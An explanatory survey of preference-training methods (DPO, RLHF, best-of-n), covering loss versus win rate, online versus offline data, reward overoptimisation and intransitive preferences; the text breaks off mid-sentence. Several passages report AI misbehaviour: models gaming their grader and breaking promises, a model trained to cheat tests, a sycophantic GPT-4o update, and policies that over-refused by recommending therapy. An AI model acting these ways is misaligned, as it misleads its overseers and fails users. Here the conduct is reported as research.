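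*Rethinking DPO* (2025) shows that the DPO loss is lowest when the rejected answer's probability is close to zero, whatever the preferred answer's probability. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that, in practice, many preferred answers become less likely after DPO training.

### Why a lower loss need not bring more wins

Zhang and Ranganath prove that one policy can have both a lower DPO loss and a lower win rate than another.

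One reason DPO's loss can improve while the win rate gets worse is that DPO normally trains on a fixed set of answers, which may not be the ones the policy later writes. Suppose a prompt has a good answer, a fair one and a terrible one, and the judge always picks the better of two. The reference model gives the good and fair answers half the time each and almost never gives the terrible one. If developers collect their pairs from this model, the terrible answer will not appear in them. Suppose training then leads the policy to give the good answer 9% of the time, the fair one 1% and the terrible one 90%. The good answer is now nine times as likely as the fair one, so with β at 0.1 the loss on those pairs falls from 0.693 to 0.589. The win rate over the reference model falls from 50% to 7%.

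The second reason is that the loss would still not be a win rate with fresh pairs from the trained policy, although those pairs would expose the terrible answer. In an example from Zhang and Ranganath, the judge prefers A to B 90% of the time, B to C 60% of the time and A to C 93% of the time. Each pair contains one answer from the current policy and one from the reference model, and β is 1.

| Policy | A | B | C | DPO loss | Win rate over the reference model |
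|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 10% | 50% | 40% | 0.693 | 50.0% |
| First policy | 10% | 60% | 30% | 0.686 | 50.9% |
| Second policy | 80% | 0.1% | 19.9% | 0.860 | 77.9% |

(The losses and win rates follow from the probabilities in the example. The published values differ, but they put the two trained policies in the same order.)

The second policy has by far the higher win rate, but its loss is worse than the loss it started with. Its probabilities imply that A beats B 99.98% of the time, but B wins one comparison in ten. They also imply that C nearly always beats B, although the judge slightly prefers B. These bad predictions rarely make the policy lose a comparison because it usually writes A. The DPO loss measures how well a policy predicts the judge's choices, while the win rate depends on which answers the policy writes.

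With enough data and perfect training, DPO reaches the same policy as RLHF, and its predictions are then correct. The proof concerns policies that have not reached this point, which includes nearly all policies in practice.

### Low loss with the wrong answer ahead

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) measured policy ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which a policy gives the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one. Most of the preference-trained models it tested scored below 60% on common datasets, although one might expect DPO to teach at least this ranking. The models are old ones, such as Llama 2 and Zephyr 7B.

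Answer length explains some of this. A language model's probability for an answer is found by multiplying its probabilities for each piece of text, so longer answers usually get lower probabilities, even though annotators often prefer them. On one dataset with four human votes per pair, four preference-trained models had accuracies of 40–42%. Adjusting for length raised these to 53–54%, slightly better than guessing.

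Perfect training would have done much better. Chen and colleagues derive the result it would give for a pair:

odds under the ideal policy = odds under the reference model × (α / (1 − α))^(1/β).

The odds are the preferred answer's probability divided by the rejected answer's, and α is the share of people who prefer the first of these answers. If α is 0.75 and β is 0.1, the ideal policy multiplies the odds by 3^10, or about 59,000. For the four models above, the ideal accuracy without the length adjustment was 93–99% at a mid-range β.

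Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on Anthropic's preference data to see where real training falls short. In the Pythia run they describe in most detail, the loss fell steadily. But when the validation loss reached its lowest point, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked incorrectly. Most of the fall in loss came from widening the margin on pairs that were already ranked correctly.

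A simple threshold explains this. Let c be the logarithm of the rejected answer's probability divided by the preferred answer's, both under the reference model. The policy puts the pair in the right order exactly when

loss ≤ −log σ(β × c).

If c is 10, the reference model assigns the rejected answer about 22,000 times the probability of the preferred one. With β at 0.1, the loss on that pair must fall by more than half, from 0.693 to 0.313, before the policy ranks the pair correctly. If c is 100 and β is unchanged, the loss must fall to 0.00005.

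Such large values of c do occur. In one of the Anthropic conversations, a user choosing a VPN says they will check a review site, and the annotator preferred a long paragraph of buying advice to the reply "You're welcome." For Pythia-2.8B, c was 458 for this pair. No reasonable amount of training would make that exact paragraph more likely than a two-word reply, but a good chatbot only has to write something similarly useful. Low ranking accuracy therefore does not prove that a chatbot is bad, and Chen and colleagues do not recommend it as a measure of quality.

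Chen and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare Pythia-2.8B's answers to 500 prompts with the reference model's at several points during DPO training. At first, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together. As the policy's weights moved further from the reference model's, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate began to fall. The test loss was still declining at that point, so a developer watching it for ordinary overfitting would have seen no warning. When the researchers gave the reference model more influence on the loss, ranking accuracy and win rate continued to move together.

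The win-rate result comes from one small model from 2023 and one dataset, so the win rate may change direction at a quite different point for a current model. The threshold is a mathematical result and applies to any model trained with DPO.

### Fine-tuning on the preferred answers

A developer can also ignore the rejected answers and train the model to imitate the preferred ones. This is plain supervised fine-tuning, and its loss is not a win rate either. Here Zhang and Ranganath can calculate what success would bring. If both answers in each pair come from the starting model and the fine-tuned model imitates the preferred ones perfectly, then

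win rate over the starting model = 0.5 + 2 × variance of the answers' average preference.

An answer's average preference is its chance of beating a random answer from the starting model. The variance is calculated across the starting model's answers to each prompt, then averaged over prompts.

Suppose good and bad answers are equally likely and a good one always beats a bad one. A good answer wins all of its comparisons with bad answers and half of its comparisons with other good ones, so its average preference is 0.75. For a bad answer it is 0.25. The variance is 0.0625, and the win rate is 0.5 + 2 × 0.0625 = 62.5%. Even perfect imitation of the preferred answers cannot exceed this rate, because a quarter of the pairs contain two bad answers and the model learns to copy one of them. If the starting model's answers are all equally good, the variance is zero and fine-tuning leaves the win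 rate at 50%.

A developer can get past this limit by discarding every pair in which the answers are of equal quality. The model then trains only on good answers, and its win rate rises to 75%, the most any policy can achieve here. The developer can also repeat the process. After one round the model gives good answers 75% of the time, and training on new pairs from that model would raise this to 94% and the win rate over the original to 72%.

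In theory, RLHF is the best of the three methods, followed by DPO and then fine-tuning, but the order reverses for how easy they are to optimise. When Zhang and Ranganath trained Pythia-2.8B on the OpenAssistant dataset, fine-tuning and DPO with a strong penalty achieved about the win rates that theory predicted, while DPO with a weak penalty and RLHF fell well short.

### Better at judging answers than writing them

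Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, tested how much it matters that DPO's training answers are fixed. They compared offline training, which uses a fixed dataset of answers, with online training, in which the policy writes new answers as it learns. They used the same loss for both, IPO, a close relative of DPO that aims for a fixed margin on every pair.

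A preference model with 11 billion parameters replaced human judges and relabelled four datasets, which covered summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and Chatbot Arena conversations. Offline policies trained directly on these labels. Online training used the same labels to train a smaller preference model, which then judged the policy's new answers, so neither method had more information about preferences than the other. Win rates were measured against a strong policy trained on the large model's own judgements.

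On all four datasets, the best online policy had a higher win rate than the best offline one. But when tested on the original pairs, the offline policies picked the preferred answer 60–70% of the time and the online policies less than half the time. The test compared how much each answer's probability had risen relative to the reference model, which largely avoids the length problem in Chen and colleagues' measure. Among offline policies, accuracy on this test was almost unrelated to win rate.

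A policy trained with a DPO-style loss can learn to rank answers almost perfectly without learning to write them. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), Razin, Lin and colleagues trained Pythia-1B with such a loss on a puzzle about routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. The policy's probabilities identified the correct route in 99.3% of unseen pairs, but it could not produce a single correct route. Razin and colleagues prove that a policy can favour every correct answer by a fixed margin while its chance of writing one rises by only a fixed factor. If that chance starts at one in a billion, a tenfold increase still leaves it at one in a hundred million.

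Tang and colleagues then tried to close the gap by changing the offline data. They saved every answer that an online run had produced and trained offline policies on the same answers in random order. This helped little except on the Arena conversations, so a wider range of answers was not enough. Answers written by the final, strongest online policy did not help much either. Performance did improve when the starting model wrote at least one of the two answers in each pair. The policy seems to learn most from comparisons involving answers it might currently give, and those answers change as it trains.

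The policies were small, with 770 million parameters in most experiments. The gap narrowed slowly as the policies got larger. Tang and colleagues did not test the best models of the time.

### Training on fresh answers

If stale answers are the problem, a developer can have the policy write new ones during training. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues varied how often this happened in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025). They started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the same base chatbot as in the Arena experiment. Athene-RM-8B, the reward model used to train the second-best chatbot in that experiment, scored the policy's answers to real user prompts. They then used DPO to train the policy on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. They also tried GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt.

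| Training | How often the answers came from an updated policy | AlpacaEval 2 win rate (GPT-4 Turbo as judge) | ArenaHard score (GPT-4o as judge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 27.3% | 27.8 |
| DPO | Never | 53.2% | 38.2 |
| DPO | Every 10 steps | 81.6% | 43.0 |
| DPO | Every 5 steps | 78.7% | 49.8 |
| DPO | Every step | 83.1% | 50.4 |
| GRPO | Every step | 75.2% | 54.3 |

Even the offline version used the base chatbot's own answers, so the difference comes from keeping those answers up to date during training. Updating every five or ten steps captured most of the gain and is more efficient, because the policy can write many answers in parallel. Both benchmarks use a fixed outside opponent, and AlpacaEval's figures are adjusted for length.

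These gains may be overstated. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a rise from 27.3% to 53.2% against the same opponent suggests that the offline policy would beat the base chatbot about 75% of the time. In the Arena experiment, offline DPO with the same base and the same reward model gave an expected win rate of only 54% when people voted. The prompts and training details differed, but automated judges may also have favoured the trained chatbots more than Arena visitors did.

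Online DPO, which trains on fresh answers, lowered an 8B chatbot's score on a mathematics test from 47.4% to 35.0% when it used user prompts. The resulting chatbot had an AlpacaEval win rate of 62.8% with GPT-4o as judge, compared with 43.5% for Meta's 70B model. The 70B model scored 67.2% on the mathematics test. Training the 8B chatbot on a mixture of user prompts and mathematics problems avoided the drop, giving a mathematics score of 57.3% and an AlpacaEval win rate of 65.6%.

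Weaker starting models may at first gain more from other models' answers than from their own. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) compared existing answers from UltraFeedback with answers written by the model being trained, and used the same automated judge to label both. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after one or two rounds of DPO.

| Starting model | Before DPO | Existing answers | Own answers | Existing answers twice | Existing, then own |
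|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% | 27.8% | 40.6% |
| Zephyr-7B, before preference training | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% | 23.8% | 33.3% |
| Phi-2 | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% | 6.4% | 4.9% |

Llama-3, which Meta had already post-trained, gained three times as much from training on its own answers as from training on existing ones. In the first round, Zephyr gained less than half as much from its own answers as from existing ones, but its own answers worked far better once it had learned from the existing ones. Phi-2's win rate fell when it trained on its own answers from the start, though all its results are so low that the differences mean little. Sun and colleagues suggest that a model first needs varied examples of what people prefer, and later high-quality ones. A simpler reading is that a model learns little from comparing its own answers until some of them are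 good.

The other objection to online training is its cost, since it needs a judge throughout, as *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) points out. A cheaper compromise is to generate one batch of the policy's answers beforehand and mix it with existing data. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) found that, for a model with 0.5 billion parameters, online reinforcement learning cost 46 times as much as the best offline methods and gave slightly lower mathematics scores. At 1.5 billion parameters, online reinforcement learning scored 58.0%, compared with 54.4% for fine-tuning. Changing the data might help more than changing the DPO loss. Of 20 loss variants tested at 1.5 billion parameters, only one differed clearly from ordinary DPO, and it was worse.

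### Choosing when to stop

Since win rate can peak and then fall, a developer may do better by stopping training early, but it is hard to know when to stop. Developers usually keep the checkpoint, or saved copy of the model, with the lowest loss on held-out pairs. In experiments in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026), that checkpoint did not have the highest win rate. Checkpoints with a higher held-out loss generally had higher win rates.

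*Olmo 3* (2025), a paper on a family of open language models, describes stopping training early by limiting the amount of preference data. Scores on different tasks peaked at different amounts and then declined, so the developers tried several dataset sizes and chose one that balanced performance across tasks. They could not have used the loss to choose this compromise.

Some easily computed measures can warn of a poor checkpoint. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) compared 16 DPO settings for agents that handle customer-service tasks. The best sign of a good checkpoint was that the preferred answers had become more likely than under the reference model. This was more informative than the margin or the accuracy. It doesn't hold universally, because in the experiments by Tang and colleagues preferred answers became less likely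 even in the online runs, which produced the best policies.

The loss can look normal even when another part of the training system is causing a problem. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) says that when the developers first ran DPO, the training converged but the model scored lower on benchmarks than before. The model processes each piece of text with only some of its parts, and a mechanism for spreading the work evenly among them was interfering with DPO. Switching off that mechanism fixed the problem.

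Zhang and Ranganath recommend choosing checkpoints by win rate, since that is what the developer wants. Chen and colleagues monitored win rate during training with an automated judge. *Provably avoiding over-optimization* calls such monitoring impossible, which is close to true for human votes. Lanchantin and colleagues used a substitute that needs fewer resources, keeping the checkpoint whose answers to held-out prompts had the highest length-adjusted reward. This reintroduces a reward model, which the policy may have learned to exploit.

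*Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) found that during online DPO for harmlessness, a rising win rate under an automated judge could mean that the policy was exploiting the judge or had collapsed into useless answers. It recommends testing the model's general abilities as well as its win rate. A judge not used in training would also be harder to exploit.

Small samples are a further problem because the checkpoint that wins most often on a few hundred prompts may have been lucky. A developer can reduce this risk by testing the best few checkpoints again on new prompts. If the aim is to beat a rival, the rival's chatbot should be the opponent in that test.

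## How the gap relates to reward overoptimisation

Overoptimisation means training past the point at which further gains in proxy reward lower the gold reward. It is usually suspected when a chatbot's win rate rises and then falls during training, as Pythia-2.8B's did under DPO. Neither reward depends on an opponent, however, so a policy can fail to gain on a rival without being overoptimised. Stopping training earlier helps an overoptimised policy but holds back one whose gold reward is still rising.

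### Diagnosing overoptimisation

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) includes a small example in which a language model is given the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and its answer is chosen by best-of-n. A small reward model provides the proxy reward used to choose the answer, and a much larger one provides the gold reward.

| Answers drawn | Chosen answer | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
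|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A muddled passage about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Between 10 and 100 draws, the proxy reward rose while the gold reward fell, which is overoptimisation. At 30,000 draws, the gold reward was higher than it had been for the sponge. Results for a single prompt are often this erratic, so diagnosing overoptimisation requires averaging over many prompts.

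In a second, invented example, every answer from a policy has a gold reward of 1.0 and every answer from a rival's chatbot has 1.2. If judges follow the Bradley–Terry model, the policy wins σ(−0.2), or 45%, of comparisons. Training then raises the policy's proxy and gold rewards by 0.5, but the rival releases a new version whose gold reward is also 0.5 higher. The policy still wins 45% of comparisons, even though optimising the reward model has improved it enough to win 57% against the rival's old version.

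Even with a perfect reward model, the win rate can also stay flat while the gold reward rises, if the gains come on prompts that the policy already wins. Or it can stay flat because voters value something that the gold reward doesn't measure.

A rising win rate doesn't rule out overoptimisation, because a policy can win more often while its average gold reward falls. Suppose all the answers from a policy and its opponent have a gold reward of 0. Training then raises 90% of the policy's answers to 1 and lowers the other 10% to −20. The policy's average gold reward falls to −1.1, but under the Bradley–Terry model its win rate rises from 50% to 66%.

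Overoptimisation is also different from overfitting, in which a model improves on its training examples but gets worse on new examples of the same task. Lambert explains in *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation* that an overoptimised policy does earn higher scores from the reward model, even on new prompts. But those scores no longer track what users want, and testing on new prompts with the same reward model won't reveal this.

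Many writers use "overoptimisation" more loosely. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists it, along with reward gaming and specification gaming, as a near-synonym for reward hacking. The paper also defines a "proxy gap" as an answer's true reward minus its proxy reward. A wide gap is not enough for overoptimisation in the strict sense, because the true reward may still be rising, only more slowly than the proxy reward.

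### The first measurements

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) saw the effect in people's choices. They trained language models to summarise Reddit posts, optimising a range of policies against one reward model. They varied the KL penalty so that some policies stayed close to the reference model and others moved far from it. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with those the posters had written.

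Light optimisation produced better summaries. With more optimisation, people's preference for the summaries fell while the reward model predicted further gains, and eventually its predictions became anti-correlated with people's choices. The experiment measured true preference as a win rate against a fixed opponent, so it shows directly that overoptimisation can lower a policy's win rate.

That experiment used an early version of the reward model. With later versions and moderate optimisation, a policy with 1.3 billion parameters beat the human-written summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size trained only by imitation. Even the later reward models had a weakness that a policy could exploit. When labellers improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the new version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model did so only 62.6% of the time.

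In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) used the split-data method described earlier, scoring the policy with a second reward model to avoid relying on human votes throughout training. They did this with models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. The two reward models' scores agreed closely early in training, but the second model's score later fell behind. Larger reward models were more robust to this divergence.

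A checking score that lags behind the training score is weaker evidence of overoptimisation than one that falls. A lag means that the training reward model overstates the policy's progress, but the policy may still be improving. The check can also miss errors, because two reward models trained on similar data may share them. Crowdworkers who compared snapshots of the policy found large improvements, though the ratings calculated from their votes did not match the reward models' predictions.

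Bai and colleagues also found that a policy can be overoptimised on some prompts and undertrained on others. Early in the project, many of their policies recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. A refusal was enough to score well on harmful requests, and the policies' scores on those requests had reached the top of the range in the preference data, while their helpfulness scores could still rise. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly fixed the problem, which an average score over all prompts could have hidden.

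### The shape of the curve

Gao and colleagues replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, which let them measure the whole rise and fall in the gold score during optimisation. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, using best-of-n or PPO, and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model. Most of the PPO runs had no KL penalty.

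They measured how far each policy had moved by d = √KL. KL divergence grows with the square of a small change to the policy, so its square root is roughly proportional to the size of the change. Two formulas fitted the gold reward:

best-of-n: gold reward = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d × (α − β × log d)

The gold reward is zero at the initial policy. The number α reflects how much the policy gains as it moves away from there, and β reflects how quickly the gains shrink with distance. Each method has its own α and β, and this β is unrelated to the one in the KL penalty.

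For best-of-n, the gold reward peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero. This happens at d = α/(2β), where the gold reward is α²/(4β). For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold reward peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5. The KL divergence of best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so each distance corresponds to a number of draws, n.

| Answers drawn | Distance d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
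| 16 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

In this example, choosing from 60,000 answers gives a slightly worse result than choosing from 100. Most of the gain comes in the first few dozen draws, and the decline after the peak is gradual. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

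For reinforcement learning, the gold reward peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where it equals β × d. If α is 1 and β is 0.4, the gold reward reaches 1.79 at a distance of 4.48 and falls to 1.10 at twice that distance. Reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a given divergence may be harmful with one method and harmless with the other. The two methods look more alike at the same proxy reward. Reinforcement learning reached the higher peak in gold reward.

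Larger proxy reward models had a smaller β, so the gold reward peaked higher and at a larger KL divergence. More preference data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Some of the difference between proxy and gold reward comes from ordinary noise, which can't by itself make gold reward fall. Suppose the proxy reward equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and the gold reward and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance. An answer whose proxy reward is 4 points above average then has an expected gold reward 2 points above average. The gain in gold reward is half the gain in proxy reward, but stronger selection still increases it. Gao and colleagues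 attribute the fall in gold reward mainly to the policy writing answers unlike those the reward model was trained on.

The gold reward in this experiment is correct by definition, so the experiment leaves out errors in people's own choices. Lambert describes an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025 and withdrew three days later because the chatbot validated almost anything users told it. OpenAI had trained it partly with a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Expert testers thought the update felt off, but it did well in offline tests. Users also preferred it in trial comparisons, so a gold reward built from such comparisons would not have revealed the failure.

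### The same curve in DPO

DPO trains no separate reward model, but it still overoptimises. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of three sizes on the Reddit summaries, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, each at seven penalty strengths. In place of gold reward, they used the models' win rate against the human-written summaries, as judged by GPT-4.

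With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. When the penalty was weak, the win rate peaked after training on about a quarter of the data. The smallest model (1 billion parameters) showed signs of overoptimisation almost at once, while the largest (6.9 billion) showed little or none under IPO. Correcting for length changed the curve but did not remove the decline.

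The formula that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well. Its error was half that of a quadratic in KL divergence, but a quadratic in d, the square root of KL divergence, fitted about as well. The evidence that win rates rise and then fall is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact shape of the curve.

Rafailov and colleagues trace the decline to the weakness described earlier, which lets probability move to answers outside the preference data. Suppose that, for the same prompt, one annotator prefers answer A to B, another prefers B to A, and the reference model gives both answers equal probability. The DPO loss is lowest whenever the policy also gives them equal probability, whether it gives each 50% or gives each 0.1% and puts the other 99.8% on an answer nobody has judged.

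### How slowly more data helps

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of more preference data. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one for the best gold reward that a policy can reach:

gain in gold reward ∝ √min(log M, K).

Here M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows.

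The argument assumes that each answer's gold reward is a random draw from a normal distribution, so the expected value of the largest of m draws grows in proportion to √log m. A KL budget of K lets a policy pick the best of roughly e^K answers, so the gain can grow no faster than √K. The data impose a second limit, because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and give no information about any others. A policy therefore can't do better than choose the best of those 2M. The lower of the two limits caps the gain. Aouad and colleagues prove that both limits hold however the developer trains the reward model, and they construct a case where the gain comes within a constant factor of the lower limit.

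To test the formula, the researchers used a 70B reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The prompts came from Arena users, and a small Qwen chatbot wrote the answers. The researchers increased the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold reward each proxy could achieve by choosing from up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts.

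With the smallest proxy and error-free labels, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M and 80.3% for √M. Across all ten settings, including some with noisy labels, √log M explained between 94.7% and 99.2%. But log M alone explained 99.0% in the first setting and fit slightly better than √log M when the smallest proxy had noisy labels. For the larger proxies, √log M fit slightly but consistently better. The experiment therefore establishes that returns diminish steeply, and it moderately supports the √log M formula.

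When data is the limit, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M from 2.83 to 3.55, so the gain in gold reward grows by about 25%. Another hundredfold increase, to 30 million, would add only 17%. (These figures assume that the gain is strictly proportional to √log M. The fitted curves also include a constant, which would change the percentages.)

Such slow growth can keep a win rate flat without any overoptimisation. Suppose each unit of √log M adds half a point of gold reward, and a policy trained with 3,000 comparisons is level with its rival. Using 300,000 comparisons instead adds 0.36 points, enough to win 59% of the time if the rival doesn't improve. If the rival also improves by 0.36 points, the win rate stays at 50%. The developer would need 85 million comparisons to match a second improvement of that size, and 68 billion to match a third.

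The gold reward has risen at every step, and stopping the training earlier would make the policy lose more often. Someone watching only the leaderboard might wrongly conclude that the developer had trained the policy too much.

This prediction is an inference from the formula, because Aouad and colleagues measured no win rates. They also selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy. The plateau appears only if the developer changes nothing except the amount of preference data. A better starting model can raise the gold reward without more preference data, and rivals that keep improving are presumably using better starting models too.

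Aouad and colleagues also use the formula to recommend that the KL budget grow in proportion to log M. A smaller budget wastes some of the data, while a larger one adds risk without raising the best achievable reward. The formula gives the height of the peak but not how far the gold reward falls beyond it.

### Learning to please the grader

Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might not hold for models that could deliberately manipulate a reward model, which theirs could not. More recent models can reason about how developers score them. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether reinforcement learning makes a model's behaviour depend more on what it has learned about its grader, the automated process that scores its answers.

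Researchers took checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training and fine-tuned two copies of each, one on each of two sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

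| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint's 87% was close to its rate before the fine-tuning, so the bigger change was the drop to 9%. Its honesty depended heavily on whether the documents described the grader as rewarding honesty, even though the leadership's stated preference was the opposite.

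Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend in coding style. On average across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints favoured the grader's preferences over those of users or developers more strongly than earlier ones did, while their handling of conflicts between other authorities changed little. Training a separate model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

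The grader in the o3 documents scored tasks with checkable results, so these experiments don't show whether training on human preferences has the same effect. If it does, a policy could do well with judges that resemble its reward model and badly with Arena's visitors. Automated tests might not give much warning, because a policy that recognises a test can also adapt to that test's grader.

### Do the defences work?

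Lambert considers overoptimisation unavoidable when the reward comes from a learned model. Developers can still limit the damage, but preventing a fall in gold reward helps less than raising its peak, and neither guarantees more wins against a rival chatbot.

Lambert's lecture names the KL penalty as the main tool in practice. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, however, the penalty had about the same effect as stopping early. At any given KL divergence, it raised the proxy reward without measurably raising the gold reward, so it widened the difference between them. They caution that other training settings might give a different result. Bai and colleagues used such a small penalty that they thought it might be unnecessary.

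A well-chosen penalty can still keep the win rate from falling. In the experiment by Stiennon and colleagues, people most liked the summaries from policies that had stayed fairly close to the reference model. But a developer has to find the right penalty strength by testing.

A developer can train several reward models, called an ensemble, and distrust answers on which they disagree. Suppose three reward models score one answer 2, 3 and 10, and another answer 4, 4 and 4. The first answer has the higher average, but the second wins if the developer ranks answers by their lowest score. This method removes errors that only one reward model makes, but not errors that they all share.

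Aouad and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which ensembles reduced overoptimisation. One is by Eisenstein and colleagues, who state in its title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) measured how well disagreement within an ensemble identifies its errors. They trained five models to predict which of two answers a language-model judge would prefer. The ensemble was right on 92% of the comparisons where its members disagreed least and 59% of those where they disagreed most. But the tenth of comparisons with the most disagreement contained only about a sixth of all the errors. A policy could exploit many of the other errors without the ensemble's disagreement revealing it.

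Another approach is to retrain the reward model between rounds on comparisons of the policy's latest answers, as Meta did for Llama 2. This approach has the best evidence from human judges. Bai and colleagues trained two chatbots with about 44,000 comparisons each and otherwise identical settings. The first chatbot's comparisons were all of answers from their original models, while two-thirds of the second's involved answers from improved versions, including earlier chatbots trained by reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second chatbot.

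The formula for reinforcement learning suggests why this might work. If a developer covers the distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the gold reward is β × d × log k higher than with a single stage. In the earlier example, two stages would raise the gold reward from its peak of 1.79 to 3.04 at the same distance. Gao and colleagues derived this result but did not test it. It assumes that each new reward model is as good as the last and that the distances add up.

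Bai and colleagues found a reason to doubt the first assumption. Their final reward model was 74% accurate on pairs of answers from the original models but 67% accurate on pairs from the latest chatbots, because good answers are harder to tell apart. They also measured the gain in human preference against another version of the same chatbot, so it doesn't show how refreshing the reward model would affect the win rate against a rival.

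In October 2026, Formenti and colleagues proposed finding a reward model's mistakes before a policy exploits them. They set up a game between two language models, in which the Leader answers a prompt and the Follower reads that answer and writes an alternative. Training rewards the Follower when the five predictors disagree about which answer is better, and rewards the Leader when they agree. People could then label the comparisons with the most disagreement, and developers could use those labels to correct the predictors.

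The share of comparisons from the game that both exceeded a disagreement threshold and were errors rose from 4.4% before training to 9.6% after. The language-model judge decided what counted as an error. Across all the comparisons, the error rate fell from 34.3% to 19.4%.

These results look less useful to a developer who pays for each label. After training, about 30% of the comparisons above the threshold were errors. Before training, the figure was roughly 44%, since about a tenth of all comparisons passed the threshold and 4.4% of all comparisons were errors that passed it. Even labelling the untrained models' comparisons at random would have found errors 34% of the time. The game produces more errors per comparison generated, but labelling a comparison costs more than generating one.

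Formenti and colleagues did not retrain the predictors on the errors their search found, so they have not shown that the search raises gold reward. The Leader won 54.9% and 50.7% of comparisons against policies trained by two other methods, with a language model as the judge. But they trained the Leader to write answers on which the existing predictors agreed, so these win rates don't test whether correcting a reward model's errors leads to a better chatbot.

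## When one score cannot represent preferences, and training on comparisons instead

Every gold reward in the experiments so far gives each answer a single number, as a reward model does. These numbers rank the answers to a prompt from worst to best. But a group of users can have preferences that fit no such ranking, even when each user is consistent. A policy trained on scores can then lose to a rival, no matter how well the reward model fits its data.

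### Three answers and three groups of users

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, and everyone votes for whichever of two answers they rank higher.

| Group | Share of users | Favourite | Second choice | Least favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | A | B | C |
| 2 | 35% | B | C | A |
| 3 | 35% | C | A | B |

Groups 1 and 3 prefer A to B, so A beats B with 65% of the votes. B beats C with 65%, and C beats A with 70%. No scores can describe this cycle, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A.

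A reward model trained on these votes still gives each answer a score. If the data cover all three pairs equally often, C gets the highest score, because it wins 52.5% of its comparisons overall, against 50% for B and 47.5% for A. Without a KL penalty, the policy that maximises this score always answers C. That policy loses 65% of its comparisons against a rival that always answers B.

Any policy that always gives the same answer has a rival like this, but a policy can protect itself by mixing. If it gives A 30% of the time, B 40% and C 30%, it wins exactly half its comparisons against every opponent. Against a rival that always answers B, for instance, its win rate is

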